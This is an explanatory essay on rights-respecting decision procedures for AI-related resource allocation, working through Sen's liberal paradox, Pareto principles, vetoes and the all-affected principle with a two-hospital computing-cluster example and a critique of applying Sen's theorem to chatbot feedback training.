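# Rights-respecting decision procedures for AI resource allocation

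## What the procedure must do, and the terms needed to describe it

A rights-respecting decision procedure is a way of making a joint choice that leaves the people it affects some power to refuse. Designers of such procedures usually also want to avoid any result that everyone involved would exchange for another available result. Economists and philosophers have worked on the tension between these aims since 1970, mostly with votes, property and personal liberties in mind. The same problem now comes up in decisions involving artificial intelligence (AI), such as when software helps choose who receives an organ, or when a town decides whether a data center may use its water and power.

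A small invented case illustrates most of the difficulty. Two hospitals share a computing cluster with one spare block of time. They can use it to run a predictive model on hospital A's patient records, run the model on hospital B's records, or leave the cluster idle. Hospital A is cautious and would prefer that nobody ran the model. If the model is run, A wants it run on A's own records, where its staff can watch the results. Hospital B is keen on the model and would most like its cautious neighbor to try it. B's second choice is to run the model on its own records, and its last choice is to leave the cluster idle.

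| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Idle | A's records |
| Second choice | A's records | B's records |
| Third choice | B's records | Idle |

### Three kinds of decision

AI can enter a decision like this from different sides, and the people who need protection change accordingly.

AI systems sometimes allocate things that people need. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) lists organ matching and survival prediction among the uses that clinicians and researchers discussed at a meeting in Toronto, where several speakers also stressed oversight by clinicians. *Who deserves a transplant?* (Euronews, 2026) gives some reason for this caution, reporting that chatbots choosing who should get a kidney decided faster and more confidently than doctors, but with less nuance. The patients on the waiting list have the most at stake, and they do not operate the system.

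In other cases people decide how much land, water, electricity or computing time to give to AI. As of November 13, American voters had decided 47 measures on data centers in 2026, of which 46 limited development and one favored it (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) describes local ballot proposals that include bans, moratoriums and limits on energy and water use. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on whether to prohibit data centers that would together draw 25 megawatts or more, and the measure needs a simple majority to pass. The town can therefore refuse, but a resident beside the proposed site has one vote like everyone else and cannot refuse alone.

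A group may also decide what an AI system is allowed to say or do. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give as examples the responses a chatbot may present, the driving behavior of autonomous vehicles, and the actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval. Such a decision usually produces a list of permitted options, and someone or something picks from the list later. The hospitals, by contrast, need to choose exactly one use for their block of time.

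Developers already make decisions about chatbot behavior on behalf of large groups, though they mostly don't describe them that way. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring model to the comparisons and then train the chatbot to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth and collapses conflicting judgments into one collective preference. With unlimited data and a fully flexible scoring model, the standard version ranks responses by their Borda score, a voting measure equal to the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule gives nobody a veto, so if one person in twenty finds a response intolerable, their objections lower its score by at most 0.05,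 which may not change its rank.

The hospital case belongs with the data centers, since the hospitals are giving computing time to a model. If a scheduling program chose how to use the block, an AI system would instead be allocating something between two institutions. If the hospitals voted on which records the model may read, they would be setting limits on its behavior. The rankings could be the same in all three cases, which is why theory that predates modern AI by decades is still useful here.

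### Options, rankings and rules

An *option* is a complete description of one outcome the procedure can choose. "The model runs on A's records and not on B's" is an option. "Split the block in half" is an option only if the cluster can do it.

Incomplete descriptions cause trouble in practice. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled two referendums for December 1, 2026, on bonds of up to $50 billion and up to $5 billion for data-center projects. As McCauley notes, these are not direct votes on whether the data center gets built. If residents reject the bonds, the center could still be built with other money, or not built at all.

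A *preference ranking* orders the options from best to worst for one party, with ties allowed. It covers every pair of options and is transitive. Since hospital A prefers idle to its own records, and its own records to B's, it must prefer idle to B's. A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, so hospital A's column would look the same whether the hospital mildly preferred an idle cluster or thought the model was a danger to patients.

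*Social choice theory* is the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. A *profile* is a full set of rankings, one for each person, and a rule assigns a collective ranking or choice to every profile it might have to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a rule as a table with one row for each profile. Leaving ties aside, each of the two hospitals could rank three options in six ways, so there are 36 profiles. With three possible results in each row, there are 3³⁶ rules, or about 150 quadrillion. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that leaves the cluster idle whatever the hospitals want.

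Theorists reduce this number by stating conditions, called axioms, and asking which rules satisfy them at every profile. Testing a rule on a few easy cases proves little, as Nicolas de Condorcet's 1785 example of majority voting shows. Suppose a third of the voters rank three options x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so whichever option wins, two thirds of the voters would have preferred one particular alternative. A committee could use majority voting for years before its members' opinions happened to fall into this pattern. Since designers rarely know in advance what people will want, they often require a rule to handle every logically possible profile, a condition called *universal domain*.

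Guarantees that strong are probably out of reach for a large AI system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model an AI system as a rule that takes people's stated preferences as part of its input. They propose counting how often the system violates a condition over a set of test inputs. One of their checks runs the system with everyone's preferences and again without them. The system fails if everybody prefers the output produced without their preferences.

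### What "everyone would reject" means

The *Pareto principle*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, rules out choosing an option when everyone prefers another available one. Both hospitals rank A's records above B's, so by this principle the cluster should not run the model on B's records.

Pareto efficiency is a more demanding version of the Pareto principle. An option is *Pareto-dominated* when another available option is better for someone and worse for nobody, and it is strictly dominated when everyone prefers the other option. If we add a third hospital that does not care whose records the model reads, running B's records is still dominated by running A's, but no longer strictly. The Pareto principle excludes only strictly dominated options, while Pareto efficiency excludes both kinds. Textbooks call the principle the *weak* Pareto principle because it excludes fewer options,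 which is confusing because it is the version that depends on strict preferences.

An outcome that everyone would reject, in this sense, is one for which there is a single other available option that everyone prefers. People need not dislike the outcome they would reject: hospital B ranks its own records second and might be content with them, yet both hospitals would prefer A's records. Conversely, everyone may hate every available plan for cutting supply in a power shortage, and still none of the plans need be dominated. Everyone must also prefer the same alternative. Suppose instead that each hospital ranked its own records first, an idle cluster second and the other's records last. Each would prefer its own records to an idle cluster, but they would not agree on an alternative, so the Pareto principle would permit the cluster to sit idle.

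The Pareto principle is a weak requirement. Bachmann and colleagues observe that an outcome can be Pareto-efficient even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else. For example, giving one user all of a town's spare electricity is Pareto-efficient if that user wants all of it. The procedure therefore needs other rules to protect individuals and minorities.

It is also less secure when people are ranking gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their agreement depends on incompatible beliefs about who will win, so it seems an odd reason for holding the duel. Two hospitals could agree to run a model for equally incompatible reasons. This objection mostly disappears when the options are complete outcomes rather than gambles.

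### Refusing, accepting and failing to agree

A *veto* is the power of a person or group to exclude an option whatever the others want. If hospital A has a veto over the use of B's records, it can exclude that option even though B ranks it above leaving the cluster idle.

*Consent* is a person's acceptance of an option, or of setting aside a protection that person holds. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, each voter assigns values to the options and sets a threshold, accepting every option at or above it. A ranking alone therefore doesn't show consent. Hospital A could rank an idle cluster above the use of its own records and accept both, or accept only the cluster. Consent can also be conditional. For example, people might agree to software that filters job applications only if tests show that its bias is low enough. Withholding consent is a veto only if the procedure requires that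 person's consent.

A *coalition* is any group of parties acting together, including a single party or all of them. Hospital A is a coalition, and so are A and B together. The term is this broad so that one definition can cover the powers of individuals, minorities and majorities.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the parties do not agree or someone uses a veto. For the cluster, the machines might stand idle. Defaults are seldom neutral. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for a change favors the side that wants no change. Sometimes there is a good reason to favor one side, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

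### Four powers that go by the name of veto

In ordinary speech "veto" covers several powers that give their holders very different things.

The power to block a change is a veto, like the one a head of state has over a bill. Its holder can stop a proposal, in which case the default applies, but cannot choose what happens instead. If every new use of the cluster needs both hospitals' signatures, either hospital can block it.

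A right to settle one's own affairs goes further, because its holder can bring something about as well as prevent it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of your own walls, which you may paint any color you like even if most of your neighbors would prefer another. In social choice theory, you are *decisive* between two options that differ only in the color of your walls, meaning that your preference settles how the procedure ranks them. Hospital A would be decisive in this way if its preference alone settled how the procedure ranked leaving a cluster idle against using it for a run on A's own records.

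A right to be heard obliges the decision-maker to listen, and perhaps to reply, before acting. Many public consultations offer only this right. It can change minds, but the decision-maker may still choose any option.

A right to appeal applies after the decision. Clarksville's city council approved the bond ordinances in July, and residents then submitted 425 signatures against each to force the referendums. The value of such a right depends on whether anyone can still undo the decision. A city can hold back bonds until the vote, but a patient who learns in March that a program passed them over for a kidney in February cannot get that kidney, whatever the appeal panel concludes. In such cases, an appeal can correct the rule for the next patient but is a poor substitute for protection before the decision.

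### The designer's decisions, in order

The order matters because early choices limit later ones. A designer who begins by handing out vetoes may promise a set of powers that no rule can provide together. The designer still has to go back and forth to some extent, because a veto is worth more to a party that likes the default. If disagreement leaves the cluster idle, and that is hospital A's first choice, hospital A can get it by refusing everything else.

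1. Check whether the intended protections can coexist with the Pareto principle. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee both at every profile, even when only two people hold protections.
2. Decide who may object, and to what. The two hospitals have rankings in the example, but the records describe patients, who might want a say of their own.
3. Decide how each protection works. It can fix how the procedure ranks two options, or it can give its holder an action to take, which calls for a *game form*: a list of the actions open to each party and the outcome of every combination, without anyone's preferences. The designer also has to say whether the holder may grant a *waiver*, that is, decide not to use the protection so that another outcome becomes possible.
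4. Where there are goods to divide, work out what each party has a guarantee of receiving and who has *priority*, a claim to be served before certain others for a particular item.
5. Set how much each group can veto. One benchmark is the *proportional veto core*, the options left when each coalition may exclude a share of all options in proportion to its size.
6. If the group is setting limits for an AI system, fit those vetoes to a range of possible outputs that nobody can list in full.
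7. Choose the default outcome, and limit what a party can extract by holding out.
8. Settle which protections to keep together, and what to give up for them.

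## Check whether individual protections clash with what everyone prefers

Suppose the two hospitals that share the cluster agree on two protections. Hospital A alone decides between leaving the cluster idle and running the model on A's records. Hospital B alone decides between leaving it idle and running the model on B's records. The hospitals also accept the Pareto principle.

Together, these modest-looking requirements rule out every option. Hospital A most prefers an idle cluster, so A's right puts idle above A's records. Hospital B least prefers an idle cluster, so B's right puts B's records above idle. Both hospitals prefer A's records to B's, so the Pareto principle puts A's records above B's. These rankings form a cycle, so any choice either overrides a hospital's right or leaves both hospitals with an option they would exchange for another.

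The rankings come from Sen, whose own example was about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a less prudish man read it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's private choices are not independent, because at most one of them can read the book. Sharing a single cluster links the hospitals' choices in the same way, but the problem remains if each hospital has its own machine and decides alone whether to run the model on its own records. Suppose A's order, from best to worst, is no runs, a run at A only, a run at B only, runs at both. B's order is runs at both, A only, B only, no runs. Hospital A prefers not to run the model whatever B does, and B prefers to run it whatever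 A does. The result is a run at B only, although both hospitals would have preferred a run at A only.

### Sen's theorem and its proof

Sen proved that if a procedure meets three conditions, then for some profile and some set of available options, every option in the set loses to another. The conditions are that the procedure satisfies universal domain, follows the Pareto principle in ranking every pair of options, and makes at least two people each decisive over at least one pair, which Sen called minimal liberalism.

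Sen requires at least two decisive people because, as Gammie notes in *Theory Sen*, a dictatorship would pass as liberal if one were enough. Sen's theorem assumes very little about the collective ranking. Kenneth Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem requires that ranking to be transitive, and requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Sen assumes neither, so a designer who escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up one of these requirements still faces Sen's.

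The proof exhibits a bad profile for each way in which the two protected pairs can overlap. Call their holders persons 1 and 2.

Suppose both people are decisive over the same pair, x and y. If person 1 prefers x and person 2 prefers y, the procedure must rank each option above the other, which is impossible.

Suppose the two pairs share one option, x, so that person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over x and z. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the options x, y, z, and person 2 ranks them y, z, x. Everyone else ranks y above z and may place x anywhere. Then x beats y by person 1's right, y beats z because everyone prefers it, and z beats x by person 2's right. This is the hospital case, with idle as x.

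The remaining possibility is that the pairs share no option. Suppose the hospitals have agreed to use the block of time and need to settle whose records the model reads and whether staff first remove the patients' names and addresses. Each hospital is decisive over the redaction of its own records. Hospital A prefers redacted runs, which it regards as harmless, and would rather they used B's records. If the model reads full records, A wants them to be its own so that its staff can watch. Hospital B prefers full records because they give better results, and would rather the model read A's. If the records are redacted, B would rather they were its own, so that the poorer results at least concern its own patients.

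| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | B's records, redacted | A's records, full |
| Second choice | A's records, redacted | B's records, full |
| Third choice | A's records, full | B's records, redacted |
| Fourth choice | B's records, full | A's records, redacted |

Under Hospital A's right, A-redacted ranks above A-full. Both hospitals prefer A-full to B-full. Under Hospital B's right, B-full ranks above B-redacted, but both hospitals prefer B-redacted to A-redacted, so the rankings form a cycle. In the general case, person 1 is decisive over x and y and ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, while person 2 is decisive over z and w and ranks them y, z, w, x. Then x beats y, y beats z, z beats w and w beats x. Adding other people doesn't break the cycle as long as they also rank y above z and w above x.

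Universal domain requires the procedure to handle all these profiles, so the theorem follows. Gammie wrote out the argument for the proof checker Isabelle, which requires every case to be written explicitly. There are seven cases, depending on which of the options coincide.

Choosing from the available options without ranking them collectively avoids the conflict only if the conditions apply just to choices between two options. The hospitals could then follow the rights and the Pareto principle for every pair, yet choose A's records when all three options are available. A would have its records read although it holds a right to prefer an idle cluster. Sen closed this gap by restating the conditions for the whole menu, so that the procedure may not choose an option if everyone, or the person whose right covers the pair, prefers another available one. The hospitals then have no permissible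 choice among the three.

### Turning the proof into a test

A designer can look for the same pattern on paper, before promising anyone anything.

1. Write down the options and a set of rankings that the parties might plausibly hold.
2. For each protected pair, draw an arrow from the option its holder prefers to the other one.
3. For each pair that everyone ranks the same way, draw an arrow from the preferred option to the other.
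4. Look for a cycle, a path of arrows that returns to its starting point.

If there is no cycle, some option is safe to choose. Following the arrows backwards from any option never leads to the same option twice, so with finitely many options, the path must end at one that nothing beats.

A cycle is less conclusive because an option outside it may still be unbeaten. If only the options in the cycle are available, the procedure has no acceptable choice. But suppose a university offers to take the block of time, and both hospitals rank this second, leaving the order of the other options unchanged. Neither hospital holds a right over the university's use, and there is no option they both prefer to it, so the procedure can choose it. If the university withdraws, the procedure again has no acceptable choice.

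The choice of rankings in step 1 decides how much the test is worth. If the designer includes every conceivable profile, any two people with rights of Sen's kind will fail, by the theorem. A narrower set can separate workable protections from unworkable ones. If hospital B's order is its own records, then A's, then idle, the only arrows run from B's records to idle and from idle to A's records. Nothing beats B's records. (Hospital A, which ranks them last, may not be pleased, but it never had a right over them.)

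Step 3 requires everyone to agree, not just nearly everyone. If ten people rank ten options, each starting one place further along the same circular list, then nine of the ten prefer each option to the next, including the last to the first. A designer who drew arrows for 90% agreement would therefore find a cycle without having granted any rights. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that even a very limited extension of the Pareto principle to nearly unanimous preferences can produce cycles.

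### When rights clash with each other

Giving up the Pareto principle removes the arrows drawn in step 3. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining arrows can still form a cycle if one person wants to make the same choice as another, who wants their choices to differ.

In this example, hospitals A and B each choose between an old and a new version of the model for their own machines. A wants to use the same version as B so that they can compare results. B wants to use a different version so that they don't make the same mistakes. If both use the old version, B prefers to switch to the new one, and then A does too. Once both use the new version, B prefers to go back to the old one, and then A does too, which returns them to where they started. Each step in this cycle depends only on one hospital's right to choose its own software, not on a unanimous preference.

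Gibbard's example uses more rights than Sen's theorem does. Each hospital is decisive over two pairs: its choice of version when the other uses the old one, and when the other uses the new one. This is what people ordinarily mean by a right to decide something for yourself. Few would accept a right to paint their walls that lapsed when the neighbors repainted. A designer who finds a cycle should therefore check whether any of its arrows is a unanimous preference. If one is, the designer can relax the efficiency requirement. If they are all rights, at least one right has to change.

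### Why vetoes with a common default are different

Every party can have a veto without risking an outcome that everyone would exchange for another, provided each can veto only the options it ranks below a fixed default, such as an idle cluster. If there are finitely many options, there is always at least one that nobody ranks below the default and that is not Pareto-dominated.

To prove this, suppose we start at the default and, whenever another option is better for someone and worse for nobody (that is, dominates the current one), move to it. Since rankings are transitive, no party ever falls below its starting point. The path cannot return to an option it has left, because someone has gained since then and nobody has lost. With finitely many options, the path must end, and it can end only at an undominated option. That option is at least as good as the default for everyone, so nobody vetoes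 it.

An infinite set of options may contain no undominated one. For example, if two hospitals could have any amount of computing time short of an hour, and both always wanted more, every amount would be dominated by a slightly larger one. Gammie also proves, with the same computer check, that a finite set of options always contains an undominated one, although that result covers only efficiency, not vetoes.

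Sen's problem disappears because every veto arrow starts at the default. A cycle can leave the default only once, so it contains at most one veto arrow, and all its other arrows are unanimous preferences. The person who holds that veto would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the next, and the last to the first, which no transitive ranking allows. In the original hospital case, by contrast, the two hospitals decide different pairs of options, and their rights favor different options. A's right produces an arrow out of idle, and B's right produces an arrow into it.

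Sen proved a stronger version of the theorem in which even one-way rights are enough for the impossibility. One person can insist on x over y and another on z over w, but neither can insist on the reverse. The proof requires only that x differs from z and y differs from w. Vetoes with a common default avoid the problem because each person can insist only on the default, so x and z are the same.

The safety has a drawback. If the default is an idle cluster, hospital A can insist that the cluster stay idle, and B loses the right to use its own records.

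### How often the clash arises

A theorem that covers every logically possible profile may depend on very rare ones. In the original hospital case, only two of the 36 profiles without ties produce a cycle: the one described above and the one that reverses every ranking. For two people with protected pairs drawn from four distinct options, Julian Blau found in 1975 that 4 of the 5,625 profiles clash, counting rankings with ties. The redaction example is one of those four. Blau conjectured that clashes would become rarer as the number of people grew.

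Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, found the opposite by simulation. They placed people and 50 options at random in a square and assumed that each person prefers the closer of any two options. They then made each person decisive over a number of randomly chosen pairs and checked whether the rights and the unanimous preferences formed a cycle. Each figure below comes from 500,000 trials.

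| Number of people | 1 protected pair each | 10 pairs each | 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 67.6% | 94.7% |
| 41 | 27.4% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 60 | 70.3% | about 100% | about 100% |

Blau's guess had a reasonable basis, since larger groups rarely agree unanimously. In the simulation, groups of three all ranked an average of about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of options the same way. With 41 people, the average fell to 3.7. In large groups, therefore, rights mostly clash with other rights, as in Gibbard's example, and giving up the Pareto principle would do little to prevent this. Protecting a smaller share of the pairs doesn't help much either. With 100 options, Dougherty and Edward found a cycle practically every time, even when only 8% of pairs were protected.

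These numbers probably overstate the danger for a sensible procedure, which would not assign rights at random. In the most crowded runs, 60 people each had rights over 20 pairs, and 98% of all pairs had someone decisive over them. The program also counted a cycle anywhere among the 50 options as a clash, even if another option remained unbeaten and available. The finding is better evidence about careless grants of rights than about how likely a procedure is to have nothing to choose.

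A further experiment answers part of this criticism. Dougherty and Edward gave each of three people one yes-or-no matter of their own, such as whether to sleep on the back or the belly, which made eight options in all. A person was decisive between two options only if the options differed in that person's matter and nothing else. With all rankings equally likely, a cycle still appeared in 66.6% of trials, so confining rights to personal matters did not prevent cycles.

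The weak point here is the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, people care about a neighbor's sleeping position as much as their own, and often want to match it or avoid it. Even with only two people, rights alone produce Gibbard's cycle in one in eight profiles, because one person happens to want to match and the other to differ. Real people mostly care less about how their neighbors sleep. But they may care much more about whether a nearby hospital is feeding patient records to a model, so a designer should not assume that people will be as indifferent to how others use shared machines.

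### Private choices under uncertainty

When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can fail to respect private choices even if nobody cares about anyone else's affairs. Suppose two hospitals are each considering insurance against a breach of their own records, and the policy is worth buying if the chance of a breach is above 2%. Hospital A thinks the chance is 1% and hospital B thinks it is 3%, perhaps because they have read different reports on the same software, so only B wants to buy. A planner who judges both decisions by a single estimate will disagree with one of the hospitals about its own insurance.

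In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) shows that the problem persists when people's beliefs are vague. In the model, person i assigns each probability estimate p an implausibility score cᵢ(p), which is zero for the estimates the person finds most plausible and higher for the rest. The planner has scores of the same kind, c₀(p), and values outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with a weight αᵢ of zero or more for each person.

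Nakamura then requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences between outcomes that involve no uncertainty, and to follow each person's preference between gambles over things that matter only to that person, such as the color of their shirt. Together these requirements imply that c₀(p) is at least αᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every estimate p.

The planner must find some estimate most plausible, so c₀(p) is zero for at least one p. For that p, αᵢcᵢ(p) must also be zero, so each person either finds p most plausible too or has a weight of zero. If no estimate is most plausible to everyone, the planner has to ignore somebody. This is true even if the hospitals' views are close, or if each regards the other's estimate as nearly as good as its own.

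The result counts unanimity only for outcomes without uncertainty, so it does not depend on the kind of agreement behind the duel, where two men with incompatible beliefs both want to fight. A planner can technically meet the requirement by giving hospital B a weight of zero. The planner is then indifferent between all gambles that matter only to B, and indifference never contradicts B's preference, but few hospitals would consider their preferences respected. The result also concerns a planner who ranks everything from one point of view. If each hospital decides for itself whether to buy insurance, nobody needs a common estimate, which is a reason to treat rights as permitted actions.

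### Sen's theorem and language models

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to training chatbots on human feedback. Mishra concludes that a democratic version of this training cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one of the people who evaluate responses, and that one model therefore cannot be aligned with everyone. Mishra recommends that developers instead align models with particular groups of users, and that they disclose the voting rules they use.

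The illustration has two evaluators and three possible statements about a political party:

- Output 1: the party is fascist.
- Output 2: the party is not fascist.
- Output 3: the party's agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Evaluator A dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Evaluator B is happy to defend the party and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put Output 3 above Output 1, and that B's right puts Output 2 above Output 3. Mishra then declares this inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

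The arrow test does not support this. Both evaluators prefer Output 3 to Output 1, so that arrow exists with or without a right. B's right adds an arrow from Output 2 to Output 3. The arrows would form a cycle only if both evaluators also preferred Output 1 to Output 2, but B ranks Output 2 first. Nothing beats Output 2, so the procedure can choose it without breaking any of Sen's conditions. A clash would require B to rank the outputs in the order 1, 2, 3. B would then most like the chatbot to call the party fascist, which is the opposite of how Mishra describes B.

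The matter also doesn't seem private. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper on comparing preferences, remarks that Sen's condition is sensible when the options concern personal matters, such as the color of someone's wallpaper. What a chatbot tells the public about a political party is not personal to anyone who helped train it. Evaluator A's wish not to reveal a bias is personal, but when a developer pools many people's judgments, the chatbot's answer reveals very little about any one person. If A and B may each overrule the other about a public statement, they are dividing between themselves the power over what other people read.

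Mishra gives a better example elsewhere in the paper, of a student who does not want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. If the developer can adjust the chatbot for each student, this is much like choosing the color of one's own walls, and letting students choose is a reasonable protection. If every student must get the same response, the decision is shared, and one student's right would determine what the others read. Mishra's proposal for narrower models turns some shared decisions into individual ones. The clash can still arise, since parents and classmates may have strong views about what someone else's chatbot says, just as hospital B had views about A's machine.

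The paper's conclusion is also too strong. Sen's theorem shows that no procedure can respect both several people's rights and the Pareto principle at every preference profile, but a procedure can respect both at many profiles. Ordinary feedback training fails minimal liberalism regardless of the theorem, because it makes nobody decisive over anything.

### Does the theorem matter for real liberties?

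Economists and philosophers have argued about this for most of the theorem's history. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a historical review, covers two of the main debates, in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1971 and in *Analyse & Kritik* in 1996. Sen replied to critics in both.

Skeptics argue, roughly, that liberal societies don't try to do what the theorem shows to be impossible. No official ranks complete descriptions of the world and checks whether the town's wall colors are efficient. You have a right to paint your walls, and even if you and your neighbor would both prefer some other combination of colors, nobody has the authority to impose it. On this view, the Pareto principle was never part of liberalism, so a conflict between the two is not a problem for liberals.

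Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses another critic, the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought Sen's argument was a bad one. In Cohen's retelling, both men most want the prude to read the book. That misses the difficulty, because in Sen's version the prude would most like nobody to read it. If the prude most wanted to read the book himself, exercising his own right would produce the outcome both men prefer, and there would be no clash.

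The skeptics seem right about wall paint, but their argument is weaker for someone designing a procedure for a shared cluster, who must choose between complete outcomes and may well have promised the participants both protection and efficiency. If the designer drops the Pareto principle, the procedure may choose one outcome when everyone prefers another. This problem remains if we stop ranking outcomes and just let people act. The hospitals with separate machines each acted within their rights and still ended up with a result that both would have traded for a different one.

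A skeptic can also say that A's records are none of hospital B's business, so B's wishes about them should not count. But Sen noted that a procedure that takes only rankings as input cannot tell a busybody from someone with a legitimate worry. The prude may enjoy disapproving, or may fear how the other man will behave after reading the book. Deciding which preferences count therefore requires information about people's reasons.

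People might also see the options differently, as when one hospital regards a run as research and the other regards it as routine care. Some theorists hoped that allowing for such differences would reduce the conflict. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle with these differences included.

A version of Sen's theorem also applies to republicanism, the view held by the philosopher Philip Pettit that people are free only if nobody is in a position to dominate them. By this standard, a servant whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere. List (2004) shows this result in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* by formalizing Pettit's idea, which he finds very similar to minimal liberalism.

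List adds that republicans cannot easily use one of the standard escapes, which is to assume that the troublesome preferences won't occur. Republicans object to any protection that works only while others happen to have agreeable wishes, as in the case of the servant, or of a hospital whose records are safe only because its neighbor has no interest in them this year. If a designer wants a protection to be secure even if others' wishes change, the rankings in the arrow test must include those that the parties might come to hold, and the more rankings there are, the more likely one of them will produce a cycle.

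## Decide who may object, and to what

In the examples so far, only the two hospitals have held rights. But patients may not want a model to read their records. Other people also need the electricity that the cluster uses, and giving the model the block of time makes some other job wait. The designer has to decide which of these people may object, and to which choices, before working out how a veto operates.

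One option is to give a say to everyone the decision affects. Another is to treat certain matters as one person's own business and give no one else a say in them.

### Giving a say to everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he quickly saw awkward consequences. A city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning. People who pay more tax might deserve more votes on taxation. A Latin American friend told Dahl, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should take part in US elections because American politics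 affected them so much.

Applied to the hospitals, the principle adds to the list the patients whose records the model will read. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the list must extend further. *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) sets out his argument, which applies to the cluster as follows.

1. Suppose only the people whom the actual decision affects may take part. If the hospitals use A's records, that means A's patients, and if they use B's, it means B's patients. Nobody can know who was entitled to decide until somebody has decided.
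2. The procedure should therefore include everyone whom any option on the agenda would affect. Both groups of patients take part, although the model will read one group's records at most.
3. Somebody also chose the agenda. If the hospitals never consider lending the block to a university, that omission affects the university's researchers. The procedure should include everyone whom any possible option might affect.
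4. Almost any resource has countless other uses. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives the example of a single dollar, or an hour of someone's time. Either could go to nearly any purpose, so everyone in the world has a possible interest in it.

Goodin accepted that, ideally, nearly everyone on Earth could vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. The only restriction Goodin found convincing was to include people a decision would probably affect, rather than everyone it possibly could, and this would still include a great many people. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, Goodin suggested a limited world government that would hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote. Failing that, international law could require states to compensate them.

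Koenig-Archibugi replies that earlier decisions limit later ones. Suppose a health ministry has already barred hospitals from selling access to patient records. Drug companies then have much less at stake when the hospitals' committee meets, because it can't sell them access. Their chance to be heard came earlier, when the ministry made its rule. A series of such decisions can start with one that affects nearly everyone and end with one that affects only a small group. This makes the principle usable, but only if the people excluded from the last decision had a say in an earlier one. If the ministry never consulted patients, the hospitals can't justify excluding them by pointing to the ministry's rules.

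Some philosophers prefer an *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say to the people who must obey a decision. It produces a shorter list, but it may leave out people who should have a say. A patient doesn't have to obey anything when a model reads their records, and neither does a household whose electricity bill rises because of a new data center.

Including too many people is also a problem. Goodin argued that it does no harm, because voters with nothing at stake would choose at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that people also vote out of prejudice, trivial interests, or disapproval of how others live. Even if they voted at random, their votes would not fully cancel out. In Lagerspetz's example, a decision affects a thousand people, but a million unaffected people can also vote on it. If each of the million tosses a coin, the gap between their yes and no votes has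 a standard deviation of about 1,000. They would outvote the thousand about one time in six even if the thousand were unanimous. If the thousand split 600 to 400, the million would overturn the majority's choice about four times in ten.

People can also have a say without voting. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a public meeting, having a union negotiate on your behalf, and requiring decision-makers to review the effects on other people. They add that influence could vary with how much a decision affects someone. The hospitals could let patients veto the use of their own records while giving the grid's other customers only a hearing. This is probably the most sensible use of the principle, but it leaves the designer to judge which effects matter most. Angell and Huseby (2020) likewise point out in *The All Affected Principle* that any complete version of the theory has to specify which interests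 count.

### Keeping some matters private

A private sphere gives one person sole control of certain matters, such as the color of their own walls, however much other people care.

The designer has to decide which effects on people justify giving them a say before drawing such a boundary. The all-affected principle requires much the same decision. Lagerspetz argues that the principle must exclude "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at the thought of neighbors in a gay relationship, without letting officials decide what is good for people. A preference ranking alone does not show which preferences are nosy, as Sen noted of busybodies.

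Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, give an example in which two reasonable private spheres overlap. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The train company can let the smoker smoke freely, leaving the non-smoker to stay or go, or it can require the smoker to get the non-smoker's permission.

The smoker would most like to smoke alone, then to smoke with the other passenger there, and last, not to smoke at all. The non-smoker most wants to stay in a smoke-free compartment, and would rather leave than sit in the smoke. If the company allows free smoking, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves. If it requires permission, the non-smoker refuses and nobody smokes. Each result is one passenger's first choice, so neither is Pareto-dominated, and the company can't use the Pareto principle to decide whose right to protect.

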